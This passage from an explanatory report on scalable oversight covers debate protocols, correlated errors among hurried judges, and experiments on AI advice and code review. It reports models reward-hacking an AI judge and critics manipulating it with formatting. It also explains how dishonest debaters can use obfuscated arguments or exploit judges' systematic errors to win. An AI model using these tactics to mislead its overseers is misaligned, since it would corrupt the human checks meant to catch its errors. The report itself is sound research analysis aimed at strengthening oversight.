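where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Condorcet's result is that this chance rises with n and approaches 100%. The voters behave like repeated tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. If p is below one half, the coin favours the wrong answer and the majority's chance of being right approaches zero.

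Preventing judges from talking to each other doesn't make them independent in this sense, because they may still rely on the same evidence, learn the same methods or work in the same noisy room. When such a common cause misleads one judge, it will likely mislead the others too.

An average can hide this problem. Suppose judges have an 80% chance of spotting each flaw in five out of every six, but only a 20% chance of spotting the sixth because it lies in a source they have no time to open. Each judge spots 70% of flaws on average. A majority of five judges spots 79%, compared with 84% if each judge had an independent 70% chance of spotting every flaw. Even an unlimited number of judges would spot only 83%, slightly fewer than the five independent judges, because the majority of a large panel almost always misses the sixth flaw.

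Statisticians describe the loss with an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between two judges' chances of being right. In this example r is 0.24, so a hundred judges are worth about four independent ones, and even a million are worth no more than 1/r, or 4.2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of Condorcet's jury theorem that allows for common causes. In a very large group, the majority's chance of being right equals the chance that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither answer. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors usually share one body of evidence, so juries themselves fail the theorem's independence condition. If a witness lies convincingly, for example, most of the jurors who hear the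 testimony will believe it, however many jurors there are.

Considering each kind of flaw separately does not rescue the theorem. When a flaw lies in an unopened source, the judges' remaining mistakes may well be independent, but each judge is right only 20% of the time, which violates the theorem's other condition, that each judge does better than a coin flip. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension, because taking more of the common causes into account makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that voters always meet that other condition.

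If the judges talk before they vote, a judge who opened the source can tell the others what it contains, which helps everyone. But the judges then rely on more similar information, so their votes become more alike and combining them improves accuracy less.

### Why hurried judges tend to make the same mistakes

A shared deadline can lead judges to make the same mistake. If five judges each have three minutes to check a step that rests on a quotation, all five may read the quotation without looking it up. Judges with an hour could also all make this mistake, but they have time to try different checks, and only one of them has to find the problem and show it to the rest.

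People also share biases. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If five judges all see the AI's answer first and then look for reasons to agree with it, they may find the same reasons.

Training a model to win approval makes judges more likely to share mistakes again, because it changes which flaws they see. Suppose a model could word a flawed step in 100 ways, and judges would spot the flaw 70% of the time in 95 of them but only 40% of the time in the other five. Judges tested on randomly chosen wordings would spot 68.5% of the flaws and look competent. A model trained to win their approval will learn to use the five wordings that hide the flaw best, and the judges will then miss it 60% of the time.

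*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the same danger for debate. Asking more people removes random errors, but the only way to avoid a systematic error is to ask different questions. Even if people were wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters could steer most debates to those questions.

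As a partial remedy, UK AISI suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the human judges on a small fraction of questions, such as 1%. With perfect players, a claim can then win only if its argument would still hold if the judges were wrong on any 1% of questions. But it is hard to decide which population of questions the 1% refers to. A developer can observe the questions that trained debaters ask, but can't assume that people are right on 99% of those just because they are right on 99% of ordinary ones.

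In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever another language model judged its solution correct. The judge's approval kept rising throughout training, but the share of solutions that were correct rose only briefly and then fell.

Adding an opponent who criticised each solution before the judge decided prevented the fall. It also closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy under the lone judge and the best when training on the true answers. But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge, using bold type, capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws. In preliminary runs with no limit on the criticism's length, accuracy collapsed. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* also reports that selecting outputs for a judge's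 approval can exploit that judge's particular weaknesses, and that adding rounds of debate reduces the problem.

The judges in both projects were AI models, and a human judge probably wouldn't be swayed by capital letters. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong training against any fixed judge to find its weaknesses, however intelligent the judge is. A panel of five people with the same time limit and instructions is close to a fixed judge.

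### Obfuscated arguments

A careful judge could find the flaws described so far. But in an obfuscated argument, a false conclusion rests on many steps that each look plausible, and nobody can easily find the wrong one, even if everyone involved knows there is one. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports such arguments from experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they needed the debate to find the answer.

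Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A known test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. To argue that it is prime, a dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't say which without finding a factor. If the judge asks about one of the claims, the dishonest debater splits its range in two and makes a claim about each part, and so on.

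By contrast, in the earlier debate about the number of primes below a million, the honest agent could find the mistake at every level.

A debater can use the same trick without prime numbers, arguing for a false claim F by choosing an unrelated statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split each statement again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of which is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

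Such an obvious trick wouldn't work in a real debate, so debaters use relevant sub-claims that an honest person might also make. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

Honest arguments can also be long and made of many steps that all have to hold, so distrusting every such argument would mean distrusting some honest ones. An expert may know an answer from years of experience, but to convince someone without that experience she has to write out a long chain of steps she never consciously used. One honest physics argument had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out.

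The judge therefore sees much the same thing in both cases. One debater says the argument is sound, and the other says it contains a mistake but can't say where. The steps she checks are all correct if the argument is honest, and almost all correct if it is obfuscated. In the honest physics arguments, the two sides disagreed about individual steps by at most a few percentage points, such as 96% against nearly 100%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable, and reaching that certainty would be even harder for a judge with three minutes.

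They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if checking random parts would probably expose a mistake, either because the argument isn't too large or because it would take many mistakes to overturn it. It is less certain how often obfuscation would arise in practice. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their arguments. They also say that RSA-2048 itself wouldn't be a serious problem, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is hard and that failing to find one proves little.

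### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which an honest debater can win without finding the flaw. The two AI debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn.
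4. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.

When the prover correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, she gains points and he loses the same number. In the middle rounds, his error is the difference between his earlier probability for a claim and the probability his new estimates imply. In the last round, it is the difference between his probability and the human verdict.

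If the ten-step argument has one flawed step and neither debater can tell which it is, the estimator can give each step a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion almost no chance, because he knows that one step is false. If the prover says that 90% is too low for the step she picks, she gains 0.1 points the nine times in ten that the step is true and loses 0.9 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing. If all ten steps are true and she knows it, she gains 0.1 points every time.

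Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that leave a dishonest prover with almost no advantage. They also prove that an honest prover can win if she can correctly answer every question in her own argument and the argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose that eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. The majority disappears if two of the eight are wrong. If each of the eight has a 25% chance of being wrong, it could be that two of them are always wrong, which would make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

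In the ten-step argument, every step has to be true for the conclusion to hold. A 10% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 10. A dishonest estimator could then deny a true conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each step, and an honest prover would earn very little for exposing those errors.

Stability also determines how many debates the method saves. If each claim splits into q subclaims and the debate has d levels, checking random branches takes roughly q^d debates to expose a single flaw. Prover-estimator debate takes roughly ρ^d debates to give a useful training signal. With three levels of twelve studies each, prover-estimator debate takes about 64 debates instead of 1,728. With three levels of ten essential steps each, both methods take about 1,000, so prover-estimator debate saves none on the kind of argument this section began with.

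An honest prover who has only unstable arguments tends to lose even though she is right. A developer would therefore miss some true answers, which is usually better than accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check arguments in which every step must be exact, such as mathematical proofs, and that debate could handle conclusions based on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

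The guarantees have other limits. The bound on how much computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so it is useful only when each claim splits into very few parts. The results also hold on average over many questions and don't ensure a right verdict on each one. And the last step still relies on human judgment. If hurried people share a mistake about the small claims they see, the debaters will learn to agree with the mistake. (An earlier version of the main theorem also contained an error in its definition of stability, which the version of July 2026 corrects.)

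*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with these rules. The study used reading questions from *QuALITY* and replaced the human judge with larger AI models. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without clearly improving, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and many subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

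Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory and the way language models learn. The failure provides little evidence about whether the rules prevent obfuscation. Their main model had only one billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and they kept the debates shallow and never tested arguments with hidden flaws. Models with three and eight billion parameters also showed no clear learning, but those are still small.

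### When the parts add up to more than the whole

An estimator has to give sensible probabilities to the parts of a claim, which people are known to find difficult. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler reported that people judge an event to be more likely when its description lists some of the ways it could happen. When an event has several parts, the probabilities people give to the parts tend to add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. When there are only two possibilities, their probabilities add up to about 100%, as they should.

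Suppose a reviewer thinks a program has a 20% chance of failing (the numbers here are invented). Asked separately how likely it is to fail mainly because of bad input, a lost connection or anything else, she might say 12%, 10% and 8%. These add up to 30%, so splitting up the ways the program could fail has made it look riskier, even though the question is the same. Splitting up the ways it could succeed would make it look safer. Whoever chooses the split can therefore influence the verdict without saying anything false.

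People tend to give too little weight to possibilities that nobody lists. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, discuss how grouping several alternatives reduces the support people see for them. An overseer given a list of four possible faults and "any other fault" may therefore pay too little attention to the last category, which includes any fault the AI system failed to mention.

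The bias can also go the other way, depending on which categories the list names. In experiments by Wisniewski and colleagues, splitting an event into parts didn't generally raise its judged probability, and naming an atypical example lowered it. If the reviewer's list began with a failure caused by a leap second, she might judge failure less likely than she would with no list. A developer who knows that the listed possibilities are complete and don't overlap can scale the answers to add up to 100%, but this won't correct a misleading choice of categories.

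### Combining uncertain answers

Knowing the exact chance of error in each step isn't enough to calculate the chance of error in the whole. Suppose each of ten steps has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one step is wrong. If the steps all depend on the same assumption and fail together, the chance is 5%. If no two can be wrong at once, it is 50%. A judge who sees only one step can't tell which case applies.

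Shared assumptions are more dangerous when each piece of evidence supports the conclusion separately. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes an AI agent that has written ten research papers, each with evidence that the next AI model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If each paper had a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But the papers might all depend on the same theory of how AI models behave. If that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%.

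Every paper could pass review in this case, because each states its own uncertainty correctly and the mistake arises only when someone combines them. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, papers can be connected because AI agents share the same training, human reviewers share the same biases, or the research relies on the same methods. Some connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique. Others may involve a whole group of papers even though no two of them seem related. A larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections, so the volume of research that AI agents produce doesn't by itself make the conclusion safer.

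According to the paper, current methods don't handle this well. Debate, for example, usually treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is true, but a safety assessment has to weigh many uncertain results that bear on each other. The methods also assume that a person can answer every small question clearly and correctly, even questions on which experts disagree. If ten experts were split six to four on how much an experiment proves, a majority vote would produce a definite answer and hide the disagreement. A developer could report the split to whoever combines the results, but that person would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

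Basing the assessment on a few key papers simplifies the problem, but the assessment then depends on whether the AI agent chose the right ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes a variant in which an agent writes a few new studies that capture the findings of the larger collection. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much of the original findings the new studies had preserved. People would then have less to check. But a faithful summary of ten papers that share a false assumption would repeat the assumption, so someone would still have to question it.

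The paper makes a theoretical case and doesn't measure how often such errors occur. It suggests that researchers could begin to measure them by asking AI agents to forecast sets of related events whose outcomes are known, or by having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them.

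## How well do people with little time oversee AI systems?

A story in *QuALITY* takes about 20 minutes to read. Several research teams have used these stories to test whether human judges who haven't read the text can answer hard questions about it when two debaters argue for different answers. The judge represents an overseer who has a few minutes to check something that needs far longer. The debaters have read the story, so they represent AI systems that know more than the overseer does.

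### Debates about an unread story

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and five times as much if that answer was wrong.

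The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers and could always search the story. With the story alone, they got 62–70% right, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. They got 72–74% right when they also had the quotations, and 68–72% when they had both quotations and arguments. The quotations helped even though half of them came from someone defending a wrong answer, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

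Neither writer had replied to the other, which may have made the wrong arguments harder to detect. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a second round in which the writers attacked each other's arguments. It also used the best 16 of 32 judges from a trial and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges with the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Those who also read both rounds of arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The arguments had no significant effect on accuracy.

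Judges did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where most of the debaters belonged to a university debate team. Judges couldn't open the story at all, but they could question the debaters, and the software highlighted quotations that matched the text. There was no time limit. Judges stopped when they wanted to and received a score that penalised delay:

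score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of extra rounds she asked for. An extra round was worthwhile only if it raised p by a relative 3.5% or so, for example from 80% to 83%.

Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single advisor, who argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 in sessions with a single advisor, and showed the judge only 3.5% of the story.

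Many of the remaining mistakes came from judges stopping too soon. In 25% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the judge had stopped after one round, and in another 8% she had stopped immediately after changing her mind. In both cases, nobody had a chance to answer the argument that persuaded her. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in such cases.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage, with judges right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after talking to a single AI advisor. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from a slightly later model, GPT-4-Turbo, by having it draft each argument 16 times and using the most persuasive draft. Their 21 judges were right 88% of the time after a debate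 and 78% after hearing a single advisor. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

| Experiment | Time or length | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | 72–74% (story and quotations) | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 5 minutes | 75% (story and quotations) | 72% |
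| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 1,000 words | 74% (single advisor) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Up to 900 words | 78% (single advisor) | 88% |

Khan and colleagues' judges spent over a thousand hours on at most 6,476 judgments, an average of more than nine minutes each. They were not especially hurried, since they had six times as long as the first crowd workers, though this was still less than half the time it takes to read a story.

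### Time, information or an opponent?

The later experiments changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change made judges more accurate. A judge may benefit from more time, better information or hearing someone argue the other side, and a developer would have to pay for each separately.

There is little evidence on how time limits affect judges' accuracy. In a pilot for the single-round experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and accuracy hardly changed. The slight improvement was mainly among judges who had only the story to search. Judges with quotations already had some of what a longer search would have found. Even two minutes may have been too short to make a difference, and none of the four experiments compared longer limits, such as five minutes and fifteen.

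Better information helped. In the single-round experiment, adding quotations raised accuracy by four to ten points without any extra time. Khan and colleagues also ran debates before an AI judge, with and without verified quotations. The judge was less accurate without them because a dishonest debater could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations and no arguments. Khan and colleagues warn that where nobody can verify the evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

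Comparing debate with a single advisor is the best test of whether an opposing voice helps, because both formats allowed the same total number of words and gave the judge verified quotations. Debate was ten points better in both experiments. The main danger of a single advisor is that he can leave out the passage that proves him wrong, which an opponent in a debate can supply without being asked. More than half of the mistakes with human advisors, and about three-quarters of those with AI advisors, involved a judge who failed to get such evidence out of a dishonest advisor.

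This may explain why opposing arguments didn't help in the 2022 experiments. Those judges already had quotations chosen by both sides, so the arguments gave them little new evidence. A developer who can already show overseers the best evidence for and against an answer may therefore gain less from adding a debate.

In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. This helps short-horizon overseers, since reading a finished debate is quicker than taking part in one. The most common cause of wrong verdicts, found in 67% of them, was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Today's far stronger models would probably choose better quotations, but they would also be better at defending wrong answers.

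### Debates about contested facts

Overseers often have an opinion about the answer before they start, which people judging questions about a science-fiction story rarely do. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges first assessed claims, such as that cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. They then heard from either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o advisor, who cited scientific sources over three rounds. Each session took about 11 minutes.

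| | Right before | Right after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.231 |
| Single advisor | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.335 |

The single advisor argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and judges were only moderately good at noticing. Of the judges who began with a wrong answer, 75% switched when the advisor argued for the right one, but 51% of those who began with the right answer also switched when the advisor argued against it. Mainstream judges were misled more often, with 60% giving up a right answer when the advisor opposed it.

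Debate protected judges much better than a single advisor did, but it left them overconfident. A judge who was right 70% of the time and always said "70%" would have a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Debate judges scored worse than that, even though they could vary their confidence from claim to claim. Judges who heard a single advisor scored worse than 0.25, which they would have got by always saying "50%".

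The most recent experiment used stronger debaters and less familiar topics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people each took part in a single session. About half began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question in at most 600 words, which takes about three minutes to read.

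Judges choosing between two answers were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time after. With a single advisor, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The gain from debate looks larger than it is because the debate group started below chance. Tossing a coin after the debate would have raised their accuracy to about 50%, and the 57.6% they reached is still poor.

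Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question that the debate hadn't covered. The judges' accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was far from statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that debate corrects the underlying belief.

A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in groups of similar people, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when those who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups.

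In these experiments, hearing an opposing argument usually helped people who would otherwise have heard only one side. But none of the experiments used debaters trained over many rounds to defeat human judges, as debaters would be in practice. Obfuscated arguments, for example, might appear only after such training.

### Does slower use of AI advice lead to better decisions?

Outside debate experiments, people usually get advice from one AI system and can accept or reject it. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a discussion would make them more careful. In the study, 153 people who had been admitted to graduate school predicted whether other applicants would get in. One group worked alone. Another made a first estimate, then saw an AI model's prediction and how much each part of the application had contributed to it.

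The third group discussed the case with the AI. They first rated each part of the application. A chatbot then pointed out disagreements, used the data to answer questions, and sometimes changed its own estimate. Nobody had a time limit.

To measure reliance, Ma and colleagues calculated the weight each person gave to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

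If someone first gives an applicant a 40% chance and the AI says 60%, a weight of 0.5 means that she ends at 50%.

| | Alone | AI with ordinary explanations | AI with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per decision | 23 seconds | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Median weight of advice | – | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | – | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | – | 29% | 32% |
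| Accuracy | In between | 52.4% | 59.8% |

People who discussed the case relied on the AI much less than those who saw ordinary explanations, and were 7.4 points more accurate. But Ma and colleagues deliberately chose cases that the AI got right only half the time, so its advice was no better than chance and people lost little by ignoring it.

With a better AI, the same caution could be worth nothing. If q is the share of cases the AI gets right, a person's accuracy is

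accuracy = q × (share she gets right when the AI is right) + (1 − q) × (share she gets right when the AI is wrong)

Putting the error rates from the experiment into this formula gives a rough idea of what would happen if people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI.

| AI accuracy | Ordinary explanations | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 61% |
| 70% | 60% | 64% |
| 90% | 67% | 67% |

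The advantage of discussion disappears when the AI is right about 86% of the time. At 90%, both groups would do far better by accepting every prediction. These figures are only illustrative, because people would probably come to trust a more accurate AI more, but they show why a lower weight of advice isn't an improvement in itself. The aim is to reject bad advice more often than good advice.

The discussion helped people resist more of the wrong advice. They also rejected slightly more of the right advice, but that difference wasn't significant. Fifteen of the 48 noticed a real fault in the model, which favoured American applicants over Asian ones. People given ordinary explanations instead felt more confident than those working alone but were no more accurate.

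We cannot tell how much of this was due to the extra time, because the discussion also gave people data they could question and an AI that challenged their views. The AI also sometimes moved its estimate towards the person's, which gave the person less reason to move towards the AI's. A discussion took ten times as long as deciding alone, and its advantage in accuracy was not significant.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on court work. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, court staff check whether the plaintiff's paperwork meets the requirements for an automatic win, and typically spend about four minutes on each case. In the simulation, less experienced participants had up to ten minutes per case, and some had an AI assistant that flagged possible problems.

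If time ran out, the software marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. Slow reviewers therefore became more lenient without deciding to, much as hurried patent examiners grant more patents. A developer who sets a time limit for overseers also has to choose what happens when an overseer misses it, and approving by default is dangerous if the AI's action could do serious harm.

Everyone had the same ten-minute limit, so the experiment tests the value of the assistant, not the effect of the deadline. Under a deadline, people might accept advice because that is quicker than checking it, or ignore it because they have no time to read the explanation. To measure these effects, researchers would have to vary the time limit and the accuracy of the advice independently, and count both how often people reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice.

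### Reviewing AI-written code

Software companies already depend on people with limited time to check large amounts of AI output. Developers usually submit changes to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they produced within a year.

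They roughly reached the target in ten months. The company's total changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each person had about twice as many to review.

| Share of code changes with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

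Because the company now handles more changes, the number without human review has grown faster than their share. For every 100 changes it used to handle, about 11 had no human review. It now handles about 310, of which roughly 99 have none, a ninefold increase. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments per month, but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before.

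A reviewer who approves a good change without comment may have read it closely and had nothing to add. He et al. didn't measure reading time. But reviewers handled twice as many changes without writing more comments, and the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, so they probably gave each one less attention.

Even so, the share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence that the reviews were still good.

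For a faulty change to end in a revert, a reviewer has to miss the fault, someone has to notice it later, and that person has to undo the change instead of patching it. In rough terms,

share reverted = share with a fault × share of faults missed × share of missed faults that lead to a revert

In an invented example, 10% of a company's changes have a fault, reviewers miss 40% of the faults, and a quarter of the missed faults lead to a revert, so the company reverts 1% of its changes. If AI tools then cut the share of faulty changes to 5% and reviewers miss 80% of the faults, the company still reverts 1%, even though its reviewers have become much worse at catching faults.

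Code that is insecure or hard to maintain may also work for months without being reverted. And reverts don't measure whether anyone at the company still understands the program, which is one reason colleagues read each other's code. A flat revert rate would also be consistent with AI reviewers catching the faults that people used to catch. To tell these possibilities apart, the company could have experienced engineers spend several hours on a random sample of approved changes and count the problems the original reviewers missed.

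The company's experience may not be typical, because it was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending on AI tools. Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Another person reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the changes. Among the contributors it calls fleet operators, whose work showed more signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. Their work was already reviewed less often in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, at a rate of about 50%.

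When people review AI-written code, they seem to put more work into it than into human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes didn't take more rounds, but they drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. There may still be less review overall, because reviewers may study some changes more closely while many others get no attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these changes, those from people who weren't regular owners of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, which is the opposite of the pattern for code written without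 AI.

Reviewers increasingly use AI to cope with the volume of changes. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand a change or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which parts of a change deserved attention. AI gives reviewers better information, and sometimes criticism of the code, but it doesn't give them more time. The study's interviews suggest that people often turn to AI review because they are already overloaded, and the survey results don't support the idea that it removes the problem of too many changes.

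Coding agents can also ask for a person's approval before they act, such as before running a command that deletes files. These prompts call for some of the shortest judgments in AI oversight. The person may see one line and have to work out what it will do, often while busy with something else. After hundreds of harmless requests, she may also tend to approve everything. She would be better informed if the prompt explained the command's likely effect or a second model argued against risky commands, but neither would help much if she had stopped reading.

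Reverts are even less useful for judging these approvals than for judging code review, because undoing a code change doesn't restore a deleted customer database or make a leaked password secret again. A developer could instead mix in simulated requests that a careful person should refuse, and record how often people approve them in the first and last hours of a working day.

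## How should limited human time be divided?

Suppose a developer can afford 15 minutes of human time to check one answer from an AI system. One person could use all of it, or several people could share it and vote. If everyone has the speed-accuracy curve from the earlier worked example, with a one-minute delay and a ceiling of 84%, the options compare as follows:

| Raters | Minutes each | Each rater is right | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right if errors are identical |
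|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 5 | 81% | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 3 | 74% | 88% | 74% |
| 15 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Fifteen people with a minute each can only guess, because the start-up delay uses up the whole minute. Splitting the same fifteen minutes among three or five people works better than giving it all to one person if they make different mistakes, and worse if they make the same ones.

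Real groups fall between these extremes. Suppose all the raters give the same verdict on a share r of the questions, and their errors are independent on the rest. One person with 15 minutes then beats five people with three minutes each if r is above 0.28, but beats three people with five minutes each only if r is above 0.64. A developer who doesn't know r is therefore safer with three raters than with five.

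To estimate r, the developer can give several raters the same questions, with known answers, and count how often two of them are both wrong. With three minutes each, two raters would both be wrong on 7% of questions if their errors were independent and on 26% if they were identical. Above about 12%, the single long judgment is the better choice. The developer also needs to measure accuracy at three minutes and at 15, using the kind of AI output the raters will check.

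Dividing the time differently will not help with questions that everyone gets wrong, such as those whose answer is in a document nobody can open.

### Sending doubtful cases to slower review

A developer with many questions can give some of them more time than others. Suppose there are 100 questions and 800 minutes, and raters have the same curve as before.

| How the 800 minutes are spent | Wrong verdicts |
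|---|---|
| Eight minutes on every question | 17 |
| Five minutes on every question, then a new 15-minute review of the 20 least confident verdicts, half of which are wrong | 13 |
| The same, but confidence is unrelated to accuracy | 19 |

Sending doubtful cases to slower review therefore helps only if raters' confidence is informative. The figure of 13 also depends on the assumption that slow reviewers are right 84% of the time, but doubtful cases are probably harder than average. In this example, slow reviewers must be right on at least 64% of the doubtful cases for the scheme to beat spending eight minutes on every case.

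No confidence threshold catches the mistakes that a judge makes confidently. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures this problem in an AI judge that accepts its own verdict when it is at least 90% confident and otherwise hands the case off. On one benchmark, the judge would hand off about 23% of cases and still accept 21% of its wrong verdicts. On a harder one, it would hand off about 60% of cases and accept only 12% of its wrong verdicts.

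Confidence can also be useless for finding errors. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), an AI judge predicted how people would disagree about the meaning of short texts. Its confidence averaged above 90 out of 100 but was unrelated to its errors. Sending experts the cases where the judge had the least evidence reduced error by 15.0 units, while sending those where its overall uncertainty was highest reduced it by 8.2. A simple rule based on how many people had already labelled each case worked just as well as the first method. Both papers studied AI judges, but a developer could use the same rule with hurried people and give the next slow review to a case that few people have seen.

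Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested uneven time limits on people. Participants predicted whether students would pass a course, with help from an AI model that was right 60% of the time. In the first experiment, 47 people had between 10 and 25 seconds per case, in random order. When the researchers showed them a deliberately wrong prediction, they rejected it 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25.

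A second experiment with 479 people tested whether it helps to save the longer limit for cases where the AI is unsure.

| Time per case | Right on all cases | Right when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
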